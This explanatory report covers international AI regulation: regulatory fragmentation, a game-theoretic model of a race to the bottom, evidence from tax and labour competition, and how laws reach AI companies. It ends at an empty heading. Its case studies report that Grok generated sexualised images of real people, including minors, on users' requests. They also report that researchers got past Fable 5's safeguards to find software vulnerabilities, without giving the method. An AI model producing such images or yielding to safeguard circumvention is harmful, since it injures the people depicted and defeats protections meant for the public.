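# Fragmented AI regulation and the missing international minimum rules for safety, labour and data

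## Who makes rules for AI, and what a common minimum would be

AI regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments that govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Nearly all the binding rules come from individual countries, states within them, or the European Union (EU). According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review on which more than 100 experts advised, developers often build a system in one country and release it in others, and harm may occur in yet another. No international agreement requires every country to enforce minimum common rules on the safety of these systems, the treatment of the people who label their training data, or the data itself.

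In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company in California trains a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. A contractor in Kenya employs *data workers* to score the model's answers and tag violent passages. Data workers are people who label, rate or moderate material used to train or check AI systems. The finished model runs in a data centre in Singapore, and people in Germany, Brazil, South Korea and elsewhere use it through a website.

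Several governments have rules or guidance on this model's safety. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The US federal government has voluntary guidance. The EU's AI Act applies once the company offers the model in Germany, and according to Friling Law's *Global AI Regulation* (2026), a company outside the EU can sometimes come under the Act just because people in the EU use its system's output. Singapore, where the servers are, relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors, according to Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026). Several governments also regulate the data. The EU's data-protection law covers the German users' personal data, and other countries have laws for their own residents. Far fewer governments make rules that cover the workers. Kenyan employment law governs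 the contractor, and neither California's frontier law nor the AI Act sets the pay or hours of people who label data.

Companies and standards bodies also make rules for AI. Tshilidzi Marwala's United Nations University essay *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) describes three layers of rules that change at different speeds: international frameworks, national law, and industry standards from companies and from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Industry standards change fastest, and a safety protocol adopted by one large laboratory can spread sooner than a treaty. The international layer is mostly *soft law*, meaning principles, declarations and recommendations that states endorse without legal obligation. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, classes the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation and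 the AI summit declarations as soft law. A *framework convention* is a firmer instrument, a treaty that settles principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI is called a framework convention.

### The terms

A *jurisdiction* is a country, state or union that makes and enforces its own rules. *Regulatory fragmentation* means that jurisdictions have different and uncoordinated rules for the same activity. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model has binding duties in the EU but only voluntary federal guidance in the United States. An *international baseline*, or set of minimum rules, consists of duties that every participating jurisdiction enforces, whatever else it requires. One example would be an agreement that every member will make developers report serious incidents.

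Such a baseline is a *floor*, which lets jurisdictions set stricter rules, whereas a *ceiling* forbids them to. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces a US bill that has been proposed in both forms, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The original text sets a ceiling, because it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns the clause into a floor, so that the bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The full new text has not appeared, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of any AI legislation in the Congress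 that sits from January is still unclear. A floor also needs somebody to decide which laws are "more protective", which is easy when one state demands an audit and another does not, but much harder when one demands an audit and the other imposes liability.

*Harmonisation* makes the rules of several jurisdictions the same or equivalent. The AI Act does this across the EU's member states, and technical standards give companies a common way to comply. On 14 October 2026 the EU published the reference of the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that applies it is presumed to meet the Act's quality-management requirements (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026).

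Under *mutual recognition*, jurisdictions keep their own rules but accept one another's tests or approvals. Japan, for example, might admit a model because it had passed a British safety test. Marwala proposes something close to this, with certificates under an accepted technical framework that would be valid in every participating country. He would also make transparency a *market-access condition*, a standard that products or firms must meet to enter a market. To sell a model, developers would have to keep auditable records of how they trained and tested it.

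*Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging an activity so that it falls under the weakest applicable rules. Marwala compares it to a merchant docking a few miles down the coast to escape one king's tax. In a *race to the bottom*, jurisdictions or firms lower their standards in response to each other until all are worse off than if all had kept them. If one country drops a testing requirement to keep a laboratory, and its neighbour then does the same, both have lost the tests and neither has gained a laboratory. The two ideas often appear together in arguments, but a firm can move without any government lowering a standard. Marwala's essay warns of both but names no developer that has moved and no government that has lowered its standards in response.

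A law has *extraterritorial reach* when it applies to firms or conduct outside the lawmaker's territory, as the AI Act does to the Californian company above. The *Brussels effect* is the spread of a large market's rules abroad because firms adopt them everywhere. The usual example is the EU's data-protection law. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with it and then saw no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere.

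A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators often identify it by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a number that also appears in the FRONTIER Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The EU starts from a wider class, general-purpose AI models, which it defines by the range of tasks they can perform, and adds duties for those that carry systemic risk. Developers can count training compute, but Bengio and colleagues note that they can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which the training figure doesn't include. Legislators could instead use a *capability threshold*, a measured ability that triggers extra duties, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

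### Five approaches side by side

The table shows the legal force of each jurisdiction's rules as of December 2026. "Safety" means rules aimed at the risks of AI models or services. "Labour" means rules within AI policy on the pay or working conditions of data workers. "Data" means a general law on personal data, which also affects its use in AI.

| Jurisdiction | Safety | Labour | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
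| European Union | Binding | Absent | Binding |
| US federal government | Voluntary | Absent | Absent |
| US states | Binding | Absent | Binding |
| China | Binding | Absent | Binding |
| South Korea | Binding | Absent | Binding |

The safety and data columns rest mainly on *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares the official instruments of eight jurisdictions up to mid-August. Several one-word entries leave out important detail. "Binding" for the US states applies only to some of them. According to Tam's *United States*, a law-firm overview of frontier AI requirements, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut's law covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. China has no single AI statute,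 and its duties apply to public-facing services. In the EU, general-purpose models have had binding duties since August 2025, but legislators have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The US federal government has binding data rules for particular sectors but no general data statute. On safety it has kept to voluntary measures, including an accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September and ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which three federal agencies published in October. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts federal attempts so far to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

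The labour column is uniform because AI policy has mostly left data workers to ordinary employment law. That law is binding in all five places, and Legal 500's *Global AI Regulation* (2026) rightly warns against reading the lack of an AI statute as a lack of regulation. But employment law mainly protects people who work in the country that made it, and the labellers in the example work in Kenya. Rules on the use of AI on workers are separate. New York City's bias-audit rules for certain automated hiring tools, for example, protect applicants but not the people who labelled the tools' training data.

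In the table, South Korea represents the *middle powers*, economies with weight in AI markets and diplomacy but no frontier developer of their own. It is not typical of them. Singapore would be listed as "voluntary" on safety. Japan's AI statute, fully in force since September 2025, lets the government request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but not fine companies.

The wider group looks more like Singapore than like South Korea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) coded provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in nineteen countries and the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of those four areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments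 did not define general-purpose AI. The study is a working paper, and its counts describe texts, not enforcement. Even so, it suggests that these governments have chosen much the same subjects to regulate and differ over whether the rules should be binding.

### Rules that differ, rules that conflict, rules that are missing

Complaints about fragmentation run together three situations that call for different remedies.

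Where AI rules differ but don't conflict, a company can obey all of them at some cost. California bases its duties on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither category has a direct counterpart in EU law, according to a legal comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite. A developer active in both places can comply by classifying each incident twice, once under each set of rules. Large firms can afford this, but Marwala argues that small ones often cannot, so a patchwork of rules meant to restrain powerful companies may protect them from competitors.

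Rules conflict when obeying one means breaking another, which happens less often than people suggest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a possible example from Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies. He pointed to online-safety laws that require a service to verify its users' ages but restrict the personal information it can use to do so. Whether these requirements truly conflict depends on their wording. If the law bans keeping identity documents, a service can still check a document and delete it, but it might not be able to if the law bans collecting them. Schruers's association wants a single national standard, so it has a reason to describe rules that are hard to follow together as impossible to follow together.

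Some rules are missing altogether. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Rules are also missing for AI agents, systems that carry out several steps through software tools with little supervision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook comparison of six regulatory regimes, gives four of them a score of zero on the layer of the system where agents operate, and finds that no sectoral regime covers one firm's agent delegating a task to another's. The labour column above shows another gap.

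A floor, or common minimum, fills gaps in regulation but does little about differences, since every jurisdiction stays free to add to it. An industry group that wants one rulebook may therefore find that a floor doesn't improve its situation. Harmonisation or a ceiling removes differences, but if set at a low level it can also stop jurisdictions from filling gaps. People who call for "an end to fragmentation" may want either approach, so it helps to ask which they mean.

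### Four problems that cross borders

Bengio and colleagues name four problems that countries find harder to solve without strong international coordination. They do not conclude that coordination is always worthwhile, since it constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments, and can involve long negotiations between governments with different values.

*Externalities* are costs that fall on people other than those who caused them, in this case people in another country. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate it, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. In 2024, 64.5 percent of notable AI models came from the United States and 24.2 percent from China, so most governments live with choices that companies made under another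 country's law.

*Regulatory arbitrage*, in the narrow sense that Bengio and colleagues use, happens when firms relocate to avoid stricter rules. But a company may not need to relocate. The Californian developer could move only the labelling contract, or only the servers.

*Uneven governance capacity* means that some states lack the staff, expertise or legal powers to apply the rules they have. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped work under mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models has the power to act on its findings.

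Incompatible standards split markets and can make safety measures less effective. They also make regulators' work harder, though the cost to companies gets most of the attention. Two authorities that count different events as incidents cannot easily pool their records, and a fault that shows up once in each country may look like an isolated accident in both.

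## How competition between countries can pull standards down

When a government imposes strict AI rules, its own country bears the burden, while people abroad get part of the benefit. The country loses more if the rules also drive companies to a laxer neighbour. Economists study such situations with games, small mathematical models in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. A game with two countries is enough to show when competition lowers standards and when it does not.

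### The two-country game

Countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules for AI developers. Four quantities decide the result, all except the last in the same units of national gain or loss:

- *k* is the compliance cost that a country saves by being lax.
- *m* is the value of the mobile activity that a lax country draws from a strict rival.
- *h* is the total harm to expect from one country's being lax.
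- *s* is the share of that harm that falls at home. The rest falls on the other country.

Payoffs are measured against the case where both countries are strict, which counts as zero. If only A goes lax, it saves k, gains m and suffers its share of the harm, for a payoff of k + m − s·h. B loses the activity and suffers the remaining harm, for a payoff of −m − (1 − s)·h. If both are lax, neither gains activity from the other. Each saves k but suffers its share of the harm it causes plus the harm that spills over from the other, which together equal h, so each country's payoff is k − h.

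If B is strict, A does better with lax rules when k + m > s·h. If B is lax, A gets k − h with lax rules and −m − (1 − s)·h with strict ones. The difference is k + m − s·h, so lax rules are better under the same condition. A's best choice therefore doesn't depend on what B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. When k + m > s·h, both countries end up lax, and if h > k, both are worse off than if they had stayed strict.

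With k = 1, m = 3, h = 6 and s = 0.5, the saving and the prize together are worth 4, and the harm at home is only 3. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 0, 0 | −6, +1 |
| **A lax** | +1, −6 | −5, −5 |

This pattern is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country relaxes its rules partly to attract mobile activity (m), but when both do so, neither gains any, so m does not affect the result.

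If m falls to 1 while the other numbers stay the same, a country that goes lax alone gets 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so it stays strict whatever its rival does. If m stays at 3 but s rises to 1, so that all the harm falls at home, going lax alone gives 1 + 3 − 6 = −2, and the country again stays strict. When only one of these numbers changes, the tipping points are m = 2 and s = two-thirds.

The harm, h, must also lie between k and (k + m)/s, or here between 1 and 8. If it is below 1, lax rules are the better policy, and if it is above 8, each government stays strict in its own interest. Governments act on the harm they expect, so one that estimates h at 6 when it is really 10 will adopt lax rules, although a correct estimate would have kept it strict.

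Standards can also fall without any competition for companies. If ten countries share the harm evenly, s is 0.1 and each country suffers only 0.6 from the harm it causes, which is less than the 1 it saves on compliance. So every country chooses lax rules even when m = 0, and each again ends at −5. Stopping companies from relocating would not help, because countries would still not bear the harm they cause abroad.

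The game also has each country choose only once, but governments play such games repeatedly, as Devereux points out in *Tax Competition*, an overview of research on how governments compete over company taxes. If B responds to A's lax rules by going lax permanently, A gains 1 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year. A would then stay strict as long as it valued each year's results at more than a sixth of the previous year's. But B has to notice that A has gone lax, which is harder with safety enforcement than with a published tax rate. Penalties set by agreement could change the payoffs more directly.

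### What the quantities stand for

None of the four has an agreed value for frontier AI. The closest to being measurable is k, which covers evaluations, audits, paperwork, security and delay. It should exclude tests that a careful developer would run anyway. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, uses existing research on regulation and innovation to examine the cost of US state and local laws. Opportunity costs include products that nobody builds, so they are broader than compliance budgets and harder to observe. Research on other industries can suggest a range, but it can't replace data on what AI developers spend because of a particular rule.

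The quantity m covers investment, data centres, skilled jobs and tax revenue. It can be large even when no company moves, because a strict country's developers may fall behind a rival's, and a government that cares about leading in AI will count that as a loss. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, makes this argument in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026). It says Western companies divert engineers and capital into compliance while China's state-backed competitors carry no comparable burden at home. The rules it objects to include the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, so the argument only partly applies to rules on model safety. China also has binding AI rules, so the claim depends on how heavy they are in practice.

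Governments cannot estimate h from past losses, because the catastrophes that California's frontier law is meant to prevent have not happened. They have to rely on forecasts, and experts disagree about them. The share s varies with the kind of harm. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants, nearly all the harm falls where the employer uses it, so s is close to 1. When someone uses a model to help make a pathogen that spreads worldwide, the harm might fall roughly in proportion to population. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so its s would be about 0.04. A US government that counted only harm at home would then find strict rules worthwhile only if h were more than 25 times k, even with no mobile activity at stake.

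### Four ways the contest can end

Real governments and companies have more options than the players in the game. In the 2025 law article *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a contest in three steps. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in the first country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

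The article gives Google Books as one example of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright, and readers in Europe could still use the service. But the article treats evasion as fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to pursue them. In the two-country game, extending a law's reach reduces m, because a company that moves no longer escapes the rule.

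Competition between governments can lower standards. A company that gains by moving can share the gain with its new host through jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which had more and more reason to offer low taxes and light regulation as technology companies settled there, while other EU countries bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded by matching Ireland's incentives.

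The outcome of this competition depends on how far governments' preferences differ and on how much companies lose when they can't sell one product everywhere. If preferences differ but adapting a product is cheap, many local regimes can coexist. Governments tolerate some evasion to avoid retaliation, as they do in consumer protection, where companies sell much the same goods in Europe and the United States with different warranties. Lancieri and colleagues regard this as the good kind of fragmentation, since each country keeps its own rules at little cost.

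*Harmonisation* becomes likely when differences between national rules are expensive and governments' positions are close enough for them to agree. After the fall of the Soviet Union, many more countries adopted competition law, and their reviews of international mergers began to conflict. The United States and others then backed bodies such as the International Competition Network to bring the rules closer together. Such harmonisation should usually leave countries better off if they join voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to.

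*Unilateral imposition* is the Brussels effect. It works only when making several versions of a product is expensive and no other government cares enough to insist on a different rule. After the EU required USB-C charging, Apple adopted it for iPhones worldwide, starting with the iPhone 15. In the game, unilateral imposition shrinks both k and m, because a company that follows the strict rule everywhere saves nothing when another government is lax. Whether a country gains depends on whether the rule suits it.

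*Splintering* happens when governments insist on their own rules regardless of what companies lose, often because they see the technology as a matter of national security. Companies then build separate versions or withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China. Splintering can still benefit a country that values its own rules highly enough.

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation inside blocs, for example between the United States and Europe. They doubt that either a Brussels effect or worldwide harmonisation will emerge, because too many governments see leadership in AI as vital. They think wider agreement would need something like a consensus that AI threatens humanity, which in the game's terms means governments raising their estimate of h. They base this forecast on reasoning and selected examples, and do not estimate how often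 each outcome occurs.

In a shorter account of the same work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold warn that companies could also persuade all countries to accept the same light rules. This would end fragmentation and leave every country in the bottom-right cell of the table.

### Evidence from tax, labour and environmental rules

Corporate tax gives the best test of the theory, because tax rates are public and can be compared across countries. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2002) found that the average rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to under 35 percent by 2001. The fall alone doesn't prove that countries were competing, because governments might have cut rates for a shared reason, such as a change in economic opinion.

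To separate the explanations, Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, the published version of that paper, estimated reaction functions. These equations predict a country's tax rate from the rates in other countries. Using data on 21 countries from 1982 to 1999, they found that governments responded both to each other's headline rates and to each other's effective tax on an extra unit of investment. The responses appeared only between countries without capital controls, the legal limits on moving money across borders. A fashion for low taxes would probably have spread to countries with controls too. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano attributed almost all the fall in their predicted rates to the lifting of those controls, which corresponds to a rise in m in the game.

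Their 2002 version also found that countries with high taxes reacted more strongly to cuts elsewhere. In *What Drives Corporate Tax Rates Down?*, Overesch and Rincke (2011) simulated a Western Europe in which governments ignored each other's taxes, and estimated that the average headline rate in 2006 would have been about 12.5 percentage points higher than it was. That estimate depends on how accurately their model describes the way governments react. They also found no sign that countries which opened up more had cut their rates more, which fits poorly with Devereux and colleagues' emphasis on capital controls.

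Corporate tax rates did not fall to zero, although the simplest theory predicts that they would. Devereux and Loretz (2012) surveyed the research in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?* and described the findings as "at best" inconclusive. They reported that governments had widened the range of profits they taxed while lowering the rate, and that tax revenue had held steady or grown. Some estimates for US states that allow for delayed reactions find that a state raises its rate when others cut theirs. Governments occasionally state their motive for cutting rates. In 2010 the British government said it wanted the most competitive corporate tax in the G20, and according to Devereux it then cut the rate from 28 to 20 percent within one parliament.

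A government can weaken labour standards, like AI safety rules, without changing the law. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, followed 135 countries over 17 years. They used spatial estimation, which relates each country's score to the scores of other countries, and found that a cut in standards elsewhere lowered standards at home. The link was clearer in enforcement than in written law. If AI rules follow the same pattern, comparing statutes would miss much of the decline, since a regulator can keep a testing requirement but stop checking the tests.

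The 2011 working paper *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* covered 148 developing countries over 18 years and found that competition was strongest where standards were already low. In tax competition, by contrast, countries with the most room to cut reacted most strongly. The paper's labour index mainly measures workers' rights to organise and bargain, so the result may not hold for pay or workplace safety. Changes in the index are also harder to interpret than changes in a tax rate, because an index score has no natural unit.

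The same link means that when standards rise elsewhere, they tend to rise at home too, so the study doesn't show that standards must fall overall. Im and McLaren, in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, built a model in which trade raises labour standards because people want more protection as they grow richer. When more countries join the world economy, standards in a given country may fall or rise, depending on which countries it competes with. Some multinational companies also prefer places with strong labour rights, because they can find skilled workers there and protect their reputation with customers.

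Environmental research gives a clearer measure of how companies respond. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone (2002) studied the US Clean Air Act, which imposed stricter rules on polluting plants in counties that failed federal air standards. He compared polluting industries in those counties with the same industries elsewhere between 1972 and 1987. The strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output (in 1987 dollars) relative to the others. The country as a whole lost less because part of that activity moved to laxer counties. The result shows that m can be large for heavy industry within one country, but not that any government relaxed its rules to attract plants. Moving between counties is also much easier than moving abroad.

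### Why competition might do no harm

Some economists and lawyers think competition between governments is useful. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), Charles Tiebout imagined many local communities, each with its own mix of taxes and services, and residents who move to the one they like best. Competition then gives people what they want at the lowest cost, provided that people are mobile and well informed, there are many communities to choose from, and one community's decisions do not affect the others. On this view, a place with lax rules may have residents who prefer lower costs to more protection.

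The law professor Richard Revesz applied similar reasoning to pollution in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). A state that attracts a dirty factory gets both the jobs and the dirty air, so it has reason to weigh one against the other. This corresponds to s = 1 in the two-country game. A race can still happen in that case. With k = 1, m = 3 and h = 3, both countries choose lax standards and both lose 2. Revesz's argument therefore holds only if m is also small, as it is in the competitive economy he had in mind, where a factory is worth little more to a state than what the state gives up to attract it.

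Revesz also argued that minimum rules move competition elsewhere. If a federal law stops states from competing on pollution, they can cut taxes or worker protection instead. He accepted, however, that pollution crossing state borders was a good reason for federal rules.

David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can pull standards upwards. When California set strict limits on car emissions, carmakers had to meet them to sell in a large and rich market, and other states later adopted them. Companies that had already paid to comply had a reason to support stricter rules elsewhere, because those rules burdened their competitors. Vogel's mechanism works best on product features, which a customs officer or inspector can check, and less well on how a company makes the product, because identical cars can come from a safe factory and a dangerous one.

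### How far these arguments apply to frontier AI

Tiebout and Revesz both assume that harm stays within the jurisdiction that sets the rules, but the worst risks from frontier models would cross borders. Someone can use a model released in one country to attack a computer network in another, and a pathogen can spread between countries. The assumption does hold for many everyday uses of AI. A city that allows a poor automated hiring tool mainly harms its own applicants, and voters can punish the officials responsible. In such cases, competition between governments may do little damage, and differences between their rules may reflect differences in what people want. The race-to-the-bottom argument is therefore much stronger for a narrow set of catastrophic risks than for AI regulation as a whole.

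The assumption that there are many companies also fails. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so each one matters more to its host country than a single factory did in Revesz's account. In tax competition models described by Devereux and Loretz, two identical countries competing for one company bid the tax down to zero, but both can keep taxing when there are two companies. By that logic, a government competing for a single leading laboratory is in a weak position.

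The small number of host countries limits how far competition pulls standards down. Devereux and Loretz report that, in theory, taxes stay higher when fewer countries compete, since each has some market power. Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and neither could easily lose its laboratories to a small state with lax rules. Companies also like to be near similar companies, so a government that hosts such a cluster can demand more of them before they leave. Laboratories that depend on the San Francisco area for researchers and investors may put up with a good deal of regulation from California. Data centres are large, fixed and easy for a state to seize, but a company can build its next one in a different country and copy a finished model across a border in minutes.

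These facts suggest that m is fairly small if it means laboratories moving abroad, and possibly large if it means one of the two leading countries overtaking the other. Extending a law's reach does little to reduce the second kind of m, which doesn't depend on where companies are based. The United States could apply its rules to every model sold to Americans and still worry that strict rules slowed its developers more than China's. Only similar restraint in China, or good evidence that the rules slow developers very little, would resolve that worry.

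Vogel's upward pull works better for some AI rules than for others. Regulators in a large market can require that a model be tested before it is sold there. It is harder for them to check how well the developer guarded the model during training, how it used the model internally before release, or what it paid the people who labelled the data, because none of this is visible in the finished product. A company can also keep a model out of a strict market, which costs less than redesigning it. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta both held back new models from Europe and blamed regulatory uncertainty. None of these theories can show whether governments have already relaxed AI safeguards to keep up with rivals.

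Revesz's objection to minimum rules also applies to AI. If governments agreed on common safety duties for frontier developers, they could still compete with tax breaks, cheap electricity and looser data rules. For catastrophic risks, that might be an improvement. Taxpayers in the country that grants a tax break pay for most of it and can vote against it, while people abroad who would suffer from an unsafe model have no vote in the country that allowed it.

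## What each law can reach, and how AI companies can fall outside it

A company gains little by moving if the law it wants to escape still applies to it. Whether it does depends on the law's *connecting point*, the fact that ties a company or its conduct to the lawmaker's territory. A frontier model has at least six possible connecting points, and each can be in a different country. One is where the company stores the model's *weights*, the numerical values learned in training and needed to run the model.

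| Connecting point | A law that uses it | A way to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company is incorporated | US export rules, which govern what US companies send abroad | Develop the model in a foreign company without controlled US technology |
| Where training runs | Copyright law, which generally applies where the copying happens | Train in a country with wider exceptions |
| Where the weights are stored | US export rules, when weights leave the country | Keep the weights at home and sell online access, or publish them |
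| Where the model is sold | The EU's AI Act | Release it late in the EU, or not at all |
| Where the users are | The UK's Online Safety Act | Switch off the unlawful feature for users in the UK |
| Where the harm occurs | Australia's computer-crime law | Moving does not help, but the victim may never find out |

The AI Act applies to AI systems sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Where a model is stored is a weaker basis for applying a law. The Biden administration planned to add model weights to the US list of controlled exports, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

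### Four gaps

A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Recital 97 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exclusion may or may not cover a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write code for its next product. California's frontier law closes part of the gap by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and send the state summaries, but they don't need a permit.

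Legislators can regulate the publisher of a model's weights at release, but afterwards anyone may have a copy, and neither the publisher nor a regulator can recall every copy. US export rules also exempt software that its makers have distributed widely, so publishing a model's weights can take the model outside those rules.

Remote access lets people abroad send prompts to a model and receive answers while the company keeps the weights in its home country. These users may still be able to copy some of the model's ability through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

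In a staged release, a company offers a model to some customers or countries before others, and it can withhold the model from the strictest market, as Apple and Meta have done in Europe. Withholding a model protects Europeans from harm caused by using it themselves, such as bad medical advice, but not from attacks by users elsewhere. It also leaves European regulators with no sale on which to base duties for the developer.

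### Grok and blocking by location

In late December 2025 people began uploading photographs to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, and telling it to undress the people in them. According to an opinion piece in Geopolitical Monitor (2026), Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of them of minors. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act.

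On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users. But according to the statement quoted by DW, X would block the generation of such images only in jurisdictions where they are illegal.

The location block closely matched what British law required. Ofcom explained that the Act protects people in the UK and does not oblige platforms to restrict people elsewhere (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). But Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, a court can also order internet providers to block the site in the UK.

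Even the worldwide measure did not work at first. The morning after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images on X and on Grok's own website and app. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the tool also produced pictures of people in bikinis for a free account in California. This was a single early check. Ofcom said it would continue its investigation despite the new limits.

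Geopolitical Monitor blames the weak response on a lack of coordination, since each government could act only within its own territory. This explains why a block stopped at national borders. It explains less well the weak response to sexual images of children, which the same article says no country protects as free expression. Rules against those images largely existed but were hard to enforce within days. A common minimum rule would have added little without regulators who could act that fast.

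### Fable 5 and a rule about nationality

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

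The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June.

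The episode was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter covered sending the model out of the country and also *deemed exports*, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. Lawfare called the episode's effect a "global kill switch" but thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical.

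A deemed export requires a release of the technology itself, and the dispute is over what counts as a release. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights or code. Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. But programmers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules still exclude that version from deemed exports.

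If this reading is correct, the department had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States who only used the model online. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling less urgent.

xAI could sort its users by country because an internet connection gives a rough location, although users can disguise it. Anthropic had no comparable signal for nationality. A rule about foreigners therefore took the model away from Americans too, while a rule about British users left everyone else's service alone. What a law does in practice depends partly on whether the company can cheaply tell who falls under it.

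Anthropic reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If the finding is right, the order removed one company's product but left on the market a foreign developer's model that could do the same thing.

Customers in Germany or Brazil lost Fable 5 and got it back through decisions made in Washington. The United States has this power because the leading developers are there, and it doesn't always need a formal order to use it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

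### The Medicare portal and the duty to report

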